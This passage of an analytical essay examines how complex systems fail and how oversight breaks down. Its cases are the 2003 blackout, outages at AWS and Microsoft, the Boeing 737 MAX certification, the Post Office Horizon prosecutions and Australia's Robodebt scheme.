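The second is *tight coupling*, meaning there is little slack between the parts. Each step follows quickly from the last, the order can't change, and nobody can pause the process to think. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so if a lecturer falls ill, the lecture can happen next week. Operators in a nuclear plant may have only minutes to respond when something fails.

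In a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a "normal" accident because it follows from how the system is built, even if it happens rarely. He was also sceptical of adding safety devices, since each one is another part that can interact with the others. He doubted that an organisation could both let people on the spot improvise, which complex interactions call for, and keep strict central control, which tight coupling calls for.

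Amazon's failure fits this description very well. No single part was badly broken, the interaction was hard to foresee, and the empty record took effect at once. The race also required at least two enactors. AWS had three of them for the sake of reliability, so the safety measure made the accident possible. (A single enactor would have had its own obvious problem, so this is not an argument for having just one.)

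The 2003 blackout fits Perrow's theory less well. The software fault was obscure, but a line touching a tree and other lines then taking its load is about the most familiar sequence in the industry. The rule about restoring the margin within 30 minutes exists because of that sequence. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but not especially complex. In the final minutes, events moved too fast for anybody to intervene, but for almost two hours before that, FirstEnergy's main problem was that its own staff weren't talking to each other.

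Microsoft's failure falls between the two. The servers failed one after another in a pattern network engineers know well, and an overload test on the right machines might have exposed the defect. But it took several unrelated circumstances to trigger the defect, and the failure then spread faster than the engineers could interpret it.

### The case for high reliability

From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They watched crews on aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers, and the staff of a large Californian power company. All ran complex, tightly coupled systems and had remarkably few serious accidents.

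The researchers thought this was because the people trained constantly, reported their own mistakes, checked one another's work and treated small oddities as possible signs of something worse. They also followed the chain of command on quiet days, but when things got busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. If that is possible, Perrow's dilemma about central control isn't as severe as he thought.

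FirstEnergy is a strong case for the high-reliability view, because it followed almost none of the practices these researchers describe. The task force found that the utility had no procedure to keep operators informed about the state of their own monitoring tools, no adequate way to test those tools after a repair, and too little emergency training. Fixing any one of these would have cost very little compared with a blackout. MISO, which was responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's part of the grid, lacked formal authority over the utility because it hadn't signed the agreement. A high-reliability researcher could fairly say that FirstEnergy was badly run, and that this explains the blackout without a theory of inevitable accidents.

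Good habits helped AWS recover overnight, as its engineers diagnosed the problem quickly and were careful not to make it worse. But those habits hadn't revealed the race condition beforehand, and it is not obvious which habit would have. Microsoft's isolated server failures on the morning of 12 November are the kind of oddity that a high-reliability organisation is supposed to investigate. However, a company with that many servers probably has a few failing on any morning, and the important failure is much easier to identify afterwards.

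Both theories are hard to disprove, because after an accident Perrow's supporters can say that it was bound to happen and his opponents can say that the organisation wasn't reliable enough. But Perrow would advise simplifying a system or loosening its coupling, while the Berkeley researchers would advise focusing on the people who run it.

The three recent failures mostly support Perrow on this point, because the engineers recovered by loosening the coupling. AWS limited incoming work and turned off automatic removals, Microsoft brought servers back in batches, and the FAA kept aircraft on the ground. Doing this well takes the people the Berkeley researchers admired, since somebody has to realise that the system needs slowing down and have the authority to do it. FirstEnergy's operators could also have loosened the coupling by cutting off some customers, but they didn't know they were in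 trouble.

### Not knowing the fault and not knowing how it spreads

"Nobody understood the system" covers two kinds of ignorance. The code may contain a mistake that nobody has found, or people may know every part and still not foresee how the parts will interact.

| Failure | The defect | The interaction |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | The alarm program could get stuck | The backup inherited the stuck program |
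| Amazon, 2025 | An enactor checked a plan's age only once | Renewing every lease at once overwhelmed the system that managed them |
| Microsoft, 2026 | The July update made busy servers seize up | Rerouted traffic overloaded the healthy servers |

The air traffic failure belongs at least in the last column, because trouble at one router shouldn't disturb 17 centres. It isn't clear whether there was also a defect of the kind in the middle column.

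Whether a failure counts as a bug or an interaction depends on how closely one looks. The race at Amazon was an interaction between two enactors, but a programmer would still call it a bug. A practical test is whether the network could still fail in the same way for another reason after the mistake was fixed. Amazon's could, because the leases would also have expired if an earthquake or a careless employee had made DynamoDB unavailable for two and a half hours.

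The remedies differ too. Better tests find defects, and Microsoft needed to test on the machines it used. But testing will not find every defect, so in the long run it matters more to limit how far an unknown one can spread. AWS is doing both. It promised to fix the race before turning the automation back on. It is also limiting how much capacity the health checks can remove at once, and making one of its systems accept less work when its queue is long. Engineers can add these limits without knowing what the next defect will be. They also plan to test the recovery of the lease system, which would let them practise a procedure they had to improvise in October 2025.

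Unlike the failures in the benefit offices, these were not caused by forgetting. Nobody had ever understood the race condition at AWS, and the same seems to be true of Microsoft's July update. FirstEnergy's operators, by contrast, could have learned most of what they needed to know that afternoon by phoning someone who knew it.

### Did AI cause the failures of November 2026?

Within days of outages at Microsoft and the FAA, banks, Amtrak and Apple had outages too, and many people suspected a cyberattack. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026), a software engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, blames them all on enthusiasm for AI. Allen argues that executives are making bad decisions because of it, that officials have let it weaken national security, and that engineers who lean on AI are getting out of practice. Allen admits to having approved code that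 deserved a closer look.

This worry is reasonable in general. Pilots and accountants lost practice because of much simpler machines, and approving AI-written code without reading it is a lot like what AccComp's accountants did with their reports. But that doesn't show that AI caused these particular failures.

Microsoft officially attributed its outage to a faulty update, load tests on the wrong hardware, three ordinary operating conditions and a rerouting system that spread the damage. Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the outage publicly, blamed a "latent defect" in a statement quoted by Constantin. Either a person or a model could have written the update, and a full team could have chosen the wrong test hardware as easily as a reduced one. The explanation therefore neither supports nor refutes Allen's claim.

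Earlier failures suggest that AI is not needed to explain the recent ones. The fault that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms was a timing error much like Amazon's, in software that the utility had installed in 1995, when no AI could have written it. Programmers have always found such errors hard to avoid and even harder to catch in tests. Networks also moved traffic from failing machines to healthy ones, and tended to overload the healthy ones, long before language models existed.

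For the claim to cover the air traffic outage, AI would have to be linked in some way to a router in Arkansas, and the FAA describes only a technical problem. PYMNTS attributed the month's outages to ageing technology, which is at least as plausible an explanation for that outage. It explains Microsoft's outage less well, because the faulty code was four months old.

The timing isn't strong evidence of a common cause either. Large outages are frequent enough that several will sometimes fall in the same fortnight, and after the first two, journalists report smaller ones they would otherwise ignore. A better test would be to compare the number of serious outages over several years with the number of software changes companies made. If AI lets engineers make twice as many changes, and each is as risky as before, there will be about twice as many failures, even if AI writes code as well as people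 do and engineers are as capable as before. That seems a more likely way for AI to cause outages than the one Allen describes.

Staff cuts might matter more after a failure than before it. When a server fails because of a change made in July, it helps to have someone who remembers that change. Microsoft took 15 hours to start releasing its fix, while AWS found its DNS problem in 50 minutes, but the two faults weren't equally hard to find, so the comparison can't show whether Microsoft lacked people it needed.

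Microsoft could probably settle most of this dispute from its own records, which should show who or what wrote the July update, who reviewed it, who chose the test machines, and whether those people still worked there in November. Outsiders can't see those records, so for them the dispute is likely to stay open.

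## The Boeing 737 MAX and a regulator that did not know the design

A regulator can refuse to approve a product until the company explains it, which outsiders wondering about Microsoft's outage could not do. The FAA, which also certifies aircraft designs, had that power over Boeing, but it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 when many of its specialists didn't know what one piece of the aircraft's software could do. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

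The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from a pilot.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus had a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. Boeing put larger engines on the 737 instead, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The 737 sits low because it dates from 1967, when ground crews often lifted luggage by hand. Its existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the larger ones further forward and higher up. This is another example of Star and Ruhleder's installed base, since luggage handling in the 1960s limited where engineers could put an engine in 2011.

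The new position changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack. Engine thrust tended to push the nose up further, towards a stall. In one required test, a tight turn at high speed, the control column also became easier to pull, although the rules require a smooth change in force.

Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem. MCAS solved it by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the aim as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

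Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The first version worked only at high speed and could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the MAX also behaved badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. It could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect.

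Boeing's engineers didn't redo their failure analysis for the new version because they considered high speed the critical case, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, wrote the report.

Pilots were the main protection against a false activation, and Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. In ten seconds it would reach the full 2.5 degrees. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result "catastrophic". The joint review found no research to support the four-second figure, which came from guidance for test pilots, who know what fault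 to expect.

MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing assumed that the crew would fully undo each false activation, and reasoned that several were therefore no worse than one. But if a busy crew reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place after five activations, as if MCAS had activated once and nobody had responded, and the next activation starts from there.

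### Why the pilots' manuals left it out

Within hours of the managers' approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. This was a fair description of the first version, which acted only in tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make. The second version could also act in slow, straight flight. It still required a high angle-of-attack reading, but a broken sensor can produce one on any flight.

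Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company didn't want to give pilots more information than was useful. Boeing also had a financial reason, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

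### The two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

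On 29 October 2018 a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times. After about 12 minutes the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November and the FAA issued an emergency order the next day, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described it in a message on 10 November, after airlines asked for more information.

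On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA, which grounded it on 13 March and kept it grounded for 20 months.

Although some commentators blamed the crews, the Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours and had no way of knowing that MCAS existed. Manual flying skills may still have mattered, as they did on Air France 447.

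### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, selected employees check parts of a design against the rules and approve them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but in this role they are supposed to represent the regulator.

According to the joint review, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, and 45 people, only 24 of them engineers, worked in the FAA office that oversaw it. The office also had to do the checks that the FAA had kept for itself, and it had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

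Most aviation regulators delegate, and there is a good case for doing so. A regulator can't employ a leading specialist in every technology a manufacturer might use, and many of those specialists would have little to do between projects. Delegation also coexisted with an excellent safety record. Before the review, the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. The joint review concluded that extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays adequately involved. As with cockpit automation, it is impossible to tell from the record how much delegation contributed to safety, but the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless.

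The arrangement depends on the delegates telling the FAA what it needs to know. Boeing's procedures required delegates to try to solve problems inside the company first. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

### How the information got lost

| When | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation | Nothing, as no rule required Boeing to report it |
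| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system | Early briefings present MCAS as a modification that rarely activates |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful version | Flight test staff learn of the change, but key certification engineers and training officials don't |
| June 2016 | A delegate raises concerns about faulty sensor data after a test flight, and colleagues discount them | Nothing |
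| Late in certification | Boeing's delegates take over the final approval of MCAS | The FAA gives up a review it had reserved for itself |
| After October 2018 | Boeing briefs the FAA on how MCAS developed | Certification engineers review MCAS in detail for the first time |

Much of the FAA's side of this history comes from a June 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* quotes the report's finding that flight test staff knew of the change but the others did not. Insurance Journal (2020) describes the late handover to Boeing and says some engineers did not have a full picture of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

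The documents that Boeing submitted didn't help the FAA understand the design. Because the MAX was legally a changed version of an older aircraft, the FAA examined mainly the changes and what they affected, and many of the documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737. The description of MCAS was spread across several files, some of which Boeing didn't update to cover low-speed flight. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

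### Did Boeing conceal it?

The minutes of the 2013 meeting are the best evidence of concealment. Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an older system that also adjusts the stabiliser. A delegate, whose job was to represent the FAA, approved the plan. At least four delegates later knew about the ten-second test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

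Boeing was also slow to disclose that an alert didn't work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and acknowledged it only after the Lion Air crash. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

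Boeing did tell the FAA that MCAS existed, sometimes calling it new. The House committee accepts this, and also that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. The committee couldn't establish whether anyone had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he didn't know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken so long to respond to it. Teal had an obvious interest in saying this, but if it's true, Boeing's staff had also failed to inform the man in charge of the project.

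The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That criticism is a reason to be cautious about the report's wording, but it matters less for the 2013 minutes, which Boeing employees wrote.

### Or did nobody put the pieces together?

The joint review puts more weight on fragmented information. It found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the facts had gone to disconnected groups, which made it difficult for anyone to see what they implied. The FAA's review after the first crash similarly concluded that an independent reader couldn't have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment.

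The fragmentation explains why knowledge of the redesign stopped at the FAA's flight test staff. Concealment can't explain this, because Boeing had no control over whether those staff talked to their colleagues. But Boeing was partly responsible for the fragmentation. If the company had presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA would probably have demanded a separate analysis of it. According to the joint review, such an analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other means of raising the nose.

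### Or did the FAA lack the expertise?

Some of the FAA's engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the MAX, and the agency had very few specialists in how people and machines work together. In early 2021 the inspector general found that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

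But the joint review says only that staff shortages "may have contributed", and it couldn't determine how experienced the engineers were. It also says the engineers would probably have asked for more analysis if they had known the details, which suggests that they lacked information more than ability.

Fragmented information seems the best explanation of the failure, and Boeing's decision to play MCAS down seems a large part of the reason for the fragmentation. Even 24 engineers at the FAA could probably have seen the danger of relying on a single sensor if they had had one complete, current description of MCAS. Doubling their number would probably have helped less, because the extra engineers would have read the same documents describing MCAS as a modest addition to speed trim, though one of them might have questioned that description. The lack of staff probably matters most in explaining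 why the FAA handed its review to Boeing and why nobody noticed what was missing.

### How a regulator loses its own knowledge

The FAA has to choose which parts of a design to examine directly, and it can choose well only if it knows which parts are new or risky. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the agency relies on the manufacturer to identify the significant changes, and that Boeing didn't flag MCAS.

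Once the FAA delegates a check, its engineers also lose an opportunity to learn. The joint review suspected that lack of involvement had left some of them without the technical insight to judge whether the MAX complied with the rules. They would then have had more reason to delegate next time. AccComp's accountants got into a similar loop with their software, but AccComp's software wasn't trying to meet a production schedule. (The outside evaluators now working inside some AI companies also depend on the companies for much of what they know.)

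The FAA still depended on Boeing after the crashes. Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA used a simulator to test how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's authority since then

Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and activates only once each time they show a steep angle. The FAA had listed reliance on one sensor and repeated commands as the first two safety issues to resolve.

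Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it might fail. The FAA must approve the people a manufacturer selects as delegates. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the agency can also impose larger penalties on companies that unduly pressure delegates. Boeing had just settled two cases involving allegations of such pressure, for a total of $1.21 million.

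The law also created an expert panel. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel found that Boeing had reorganised its delegates in a way that made it harder to retaliate against them, but that managers could still do so, for example through decisions about pay.

A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and its summary lists two as still open. One is to update the rule for changed versions of older aircraft so that it properly covers new technology, and the other is to formalise the work of the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. Both concern areas where information about MCAS went missing.

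In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years. Boeing had earlier lost a narrower power, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA withdrew it for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternating weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA found they were reaching similar conclusions and in July 2026 let Boeing issue all the certificates again.

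Having Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks of inspections was a sensible way to test Boeing's inspectors, and it kept the FAA's own inspectors in practice. But these inspectors check whether an aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly. The two MAX aircraft crashed because of the approved design, so the result is weak evidence that the FAA would now notice another design flaw like MCAS.

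The FAA certified a larger model, the MAX 10, in October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under a 2022 law, airlines have three years to equip their existing MAX aircraft with an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

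## The Post Office Horizon and Robodebt cases: people who could not challenge a computer's output

The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX until Boeing explained it. Someone who gets a computer-generated bill has no such power and usually has to prove it wrong with evidence that belongs to the sender. In Britain, the Post Office pursued thousands of people who ran its branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them, for losses that existed only in its accounting system. In Australia, the government's Robodebt scheme billed more than 400,000 welfare recipients using a calculation that the law didn't allow.

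### How a false shortfall arises

Most British post offices are small shops run by contractors called subpostmasters. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and operated. Horizon recorded every sale, bill payment and delivery of cash. After each trading period of four or five weeks, it calculated how much cash the branch should hold, and the subpostmaster counted what was there.

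Suppose a branch starts with £10,000, takes in £50,000 and pays out £45,000, so it should hold £15,000. If Horizon records £2,000 of the takings twice, it will show that the branch should hold £17,000. The subpostmaster counts £15,000 and appears to have lost £2,000. The figures would look the same if she had stolen it, and counting the cash again won't reveal the error.

The Post Office told subpostmasters that their contracts made them liable for shortfalls, and Horizon had no button for disputing one. A subpostmaster could pay the sum herself or accept it as a debt, and to dispute it, she had to phone a helpline. Some signed accounts they knew didn't balance so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office then charged them with false accounting. In England and Wales, the Post Office brought these prosecutions itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the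 prosecutor.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. The Post Office could assume that Horizon was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed. That was plausible in 2001, but somebody should have asked why so many shopkeepers with clean records would start stealing at the same time.

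### £8,000 recorded as £32,000

In October 2015 a subpostmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland moved £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch that she also ran. She scanned the barcode on the pouch and pressed Enter to confirm that it had arrived. The screen didn't move on, so she pressed Enter three more times. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, when only £8,000 had arrived, and so showed a shortfall of £24,000.

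Fujitsu found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches over five years. Somebody had corrected most of them at the time, because the branch that sent the cash had its own record of sending it once. The dangerous errors were those that nobody could check against a second record.

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to a High Court judgment, lists this fault among 29, several of which didn't affect branch accounts. The judge dates it from 2010 to 2015, so for five years a subpostmaster could have been accused because of a fault nobody had told her about.

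She would have needed three kinds of evidence to defend herself.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit data, the full record of activity at each counter | Whether she had really made a disputed entry | Fujitsu, which charged the Post Office for requests above a yearly allowance |
| Error logs | Whether Fujitsu had seen the same problem elsewhere | Fujitsu |
| Records of remote access | Whether someone outside the branch had changed its accounts | Fujitsu |

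A case from Lepton in Yorkshire shows that the audit data could expose errors in the Post Office's management reports. In October 2012 a customer there paid a £76.09 phone bill. The reports attributed a later reversal of the payment to the subpostmaster, so the Post Office billed him for the amount, and he paid. But he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that Horizon had generated the reversal itself while recovering from a lost connection.

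The subpostmistress at Dalmellington needed the error logs, because audit data alone would presumably have shown four genuine presses of the Enter key. In February 2006, a Fujitsu engineer wrote in one such log that a different fault "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu handed over about 5,000 further log entries in September 2019, months after the High Court trial about Horizon had ended.

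Remote access was the best-kept secret of the three. The Post Office had said publicly that nobody could alter a branch's accounts from outside. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, testified that it was possible. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) found that Fujitsu had tried to keep this ability from the court until shortly before the trial.

### Lee Castleton and the burden of proof

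Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, had shortfalls totalling about £26,000 in early 2004. He called the helpline dozens of times. The Post Office sued him for the money, and he represented himself in the High Court because he couldn't afford a lawyer. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, it was up to him to prove them wrong.

The engineer who had written the log entry ten months earlier testified for the Post Office that the fault hadn't affected Castleton's branch. That may have been true, but he had no way to check it, or to find out what other faults the logs described. He lost in January 2007. The judge ordered him to pay the £26,000 plus £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt.

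In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt. But when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it held that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". The Post Office had treated every shortfall on Horizon as a real loss and left the accused to show otherwise, while failing to disclose evidence that might have helped them.

### The presumption that computers work

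Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an English court could admit a computer's record only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record.

Under the rule, a court threw out a drink-driving conviction because the breath-testing machine's clock was more than an hour wrong, although nobody doubted the alcohol reading. The House of Lords restored the conviction in 1997. That year the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the rule. It thought most computer errors were either immediately detectable or caused by people entering wrong data. The Post Office had also wanted the rule repealed, according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000, just as Horizon was reaching branches.

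Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. But she needs evidence of a fault before anyone has to look for one. With Horizon, Fujitsu held that evidence, and a judge might reasonably regard a request for all the error logs as too speculative. The duplicated pouches also refute the Law Commission's reasoning, because that error was neither obvious nor caused by wrong data.

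The effect of the repeal is less certain. Castleton lost in a civil court, where, according to Mayer Brown, no such presumption had replaced the old rule. Many defendants in criminal cases pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, so nobody tested the evidence. If section 69 had survived, a Fujitsu employee could probably have signed a certificate that Horizon was working properly. A court would have had to ask what that employee had checked, which is more than most courts did, but the certificate's reliability would still have depended on the employee's honesty and knowledge.

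### From the 2019 judgment to late 2026

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster in Wales, led about 555 claimants against the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in their favour. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) summarises his finding that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010 and only slightly better for some years after. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. Its barrister had suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a bug, but by the end the Post Office's own expert accepted that there were 11 bugs.

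The Court of Appeal then began quashing convictions one by one, but this was slow, and many of those convicted didn't want to go near a court again. After a television drama about Bates caused an outcry in January 2024, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act that May. It automatically quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own version. Legislators took the extraordinary step of overturning court verdicts without examining individual cases, which probably cleared a few guilty people. They were right to accept that, given how long case-by-case appeals were taking.

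The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. It found that some Fujitsu employees had known before the launch that Horizon could produce false data. Some Post Office staff, including senior ones, also knew or should have known, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate. When the volume was published, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Some had gone to prison or become seriously ill, and families told the inquiry of suicides. The Post Office's statement *We apologise unreservedly* reports payments of over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

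The inquiry has not yet published its volumes on who knew what. Williams first had to give the people he criticises a chance to reply. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that the police are waiting for his report before recommending charges. According to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* on 30 November 2026, the police are focusing on 15 suspects.

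The presumption is still in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in early 2025, but was wary of simply restoring section 69, which might now cover every text message and email in a rape or fraud case. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed a narrower rule, under which courts would accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime ally of the subpostmasters, said that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules than England and their criminal courts still function, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge a system's output without access to the system.

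Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, met ten days later and again in June, but computer evidence does not appear in the minutes of either meeting (*Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* and *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*). There is no sign that the presumption had changed by late 2026.

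### Dividing by 26

Robodebt involved far simpler software. Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the tax office's figures with the earnings people had reported. When they didn't match, it could divide the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and treat the result as the person's real earnings.

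Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) She is out of work for half the year and correctly claims $500 each fortnight. Then she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Real earnings per fortnight | Benefit she received | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
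|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $500 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | None | $1,000 | She made no claim |

By this calculation, she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a bill for $5,850 even though she owes nothing. The method gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but they are seldom on unemployment benefit for part of the year. It could also miss real debts. If she had concealed $200 earned in one fortnight and earned nothing in the next, the average would be $100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance.

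Officials had used averaging before, on a small scale and usually alongside other enquiries. A compliance officer would ask the employer for payroll records, which took time and limited the department to about 20,000 reviews a year. Robodebt dropped most of those enquiries and at its peak sent about 20,000 letters a week.

In the letters, the department asked people to check their income online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, the department could raise a debt against them based on averaged income, often with a 10% recovery fee. The law required the department to establish that a debt existed, but in practice recipients had to show that it didn't, even though only the department had the power to demand records from employers.

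In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Winning a case without changing the rule

Some recipients contested their debts successfully. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department cancelled or recalculated those debts and didn't appeal. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, whereas decisions at Carney's level weren't published. The department therefore kept using averages to raise debts against other recipients.

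Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and the department again dropped the debt before a judge could rule on the method. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the department refunded her money, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month and promised refunds the following year.

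The individual appeals succeeded, but attempts to get the system's rules corrected failed for almost three years. Similarly, the subpostmaster at Lepton cleared his name, but the Post Office didn't begin checking audit data in every serious dispute.

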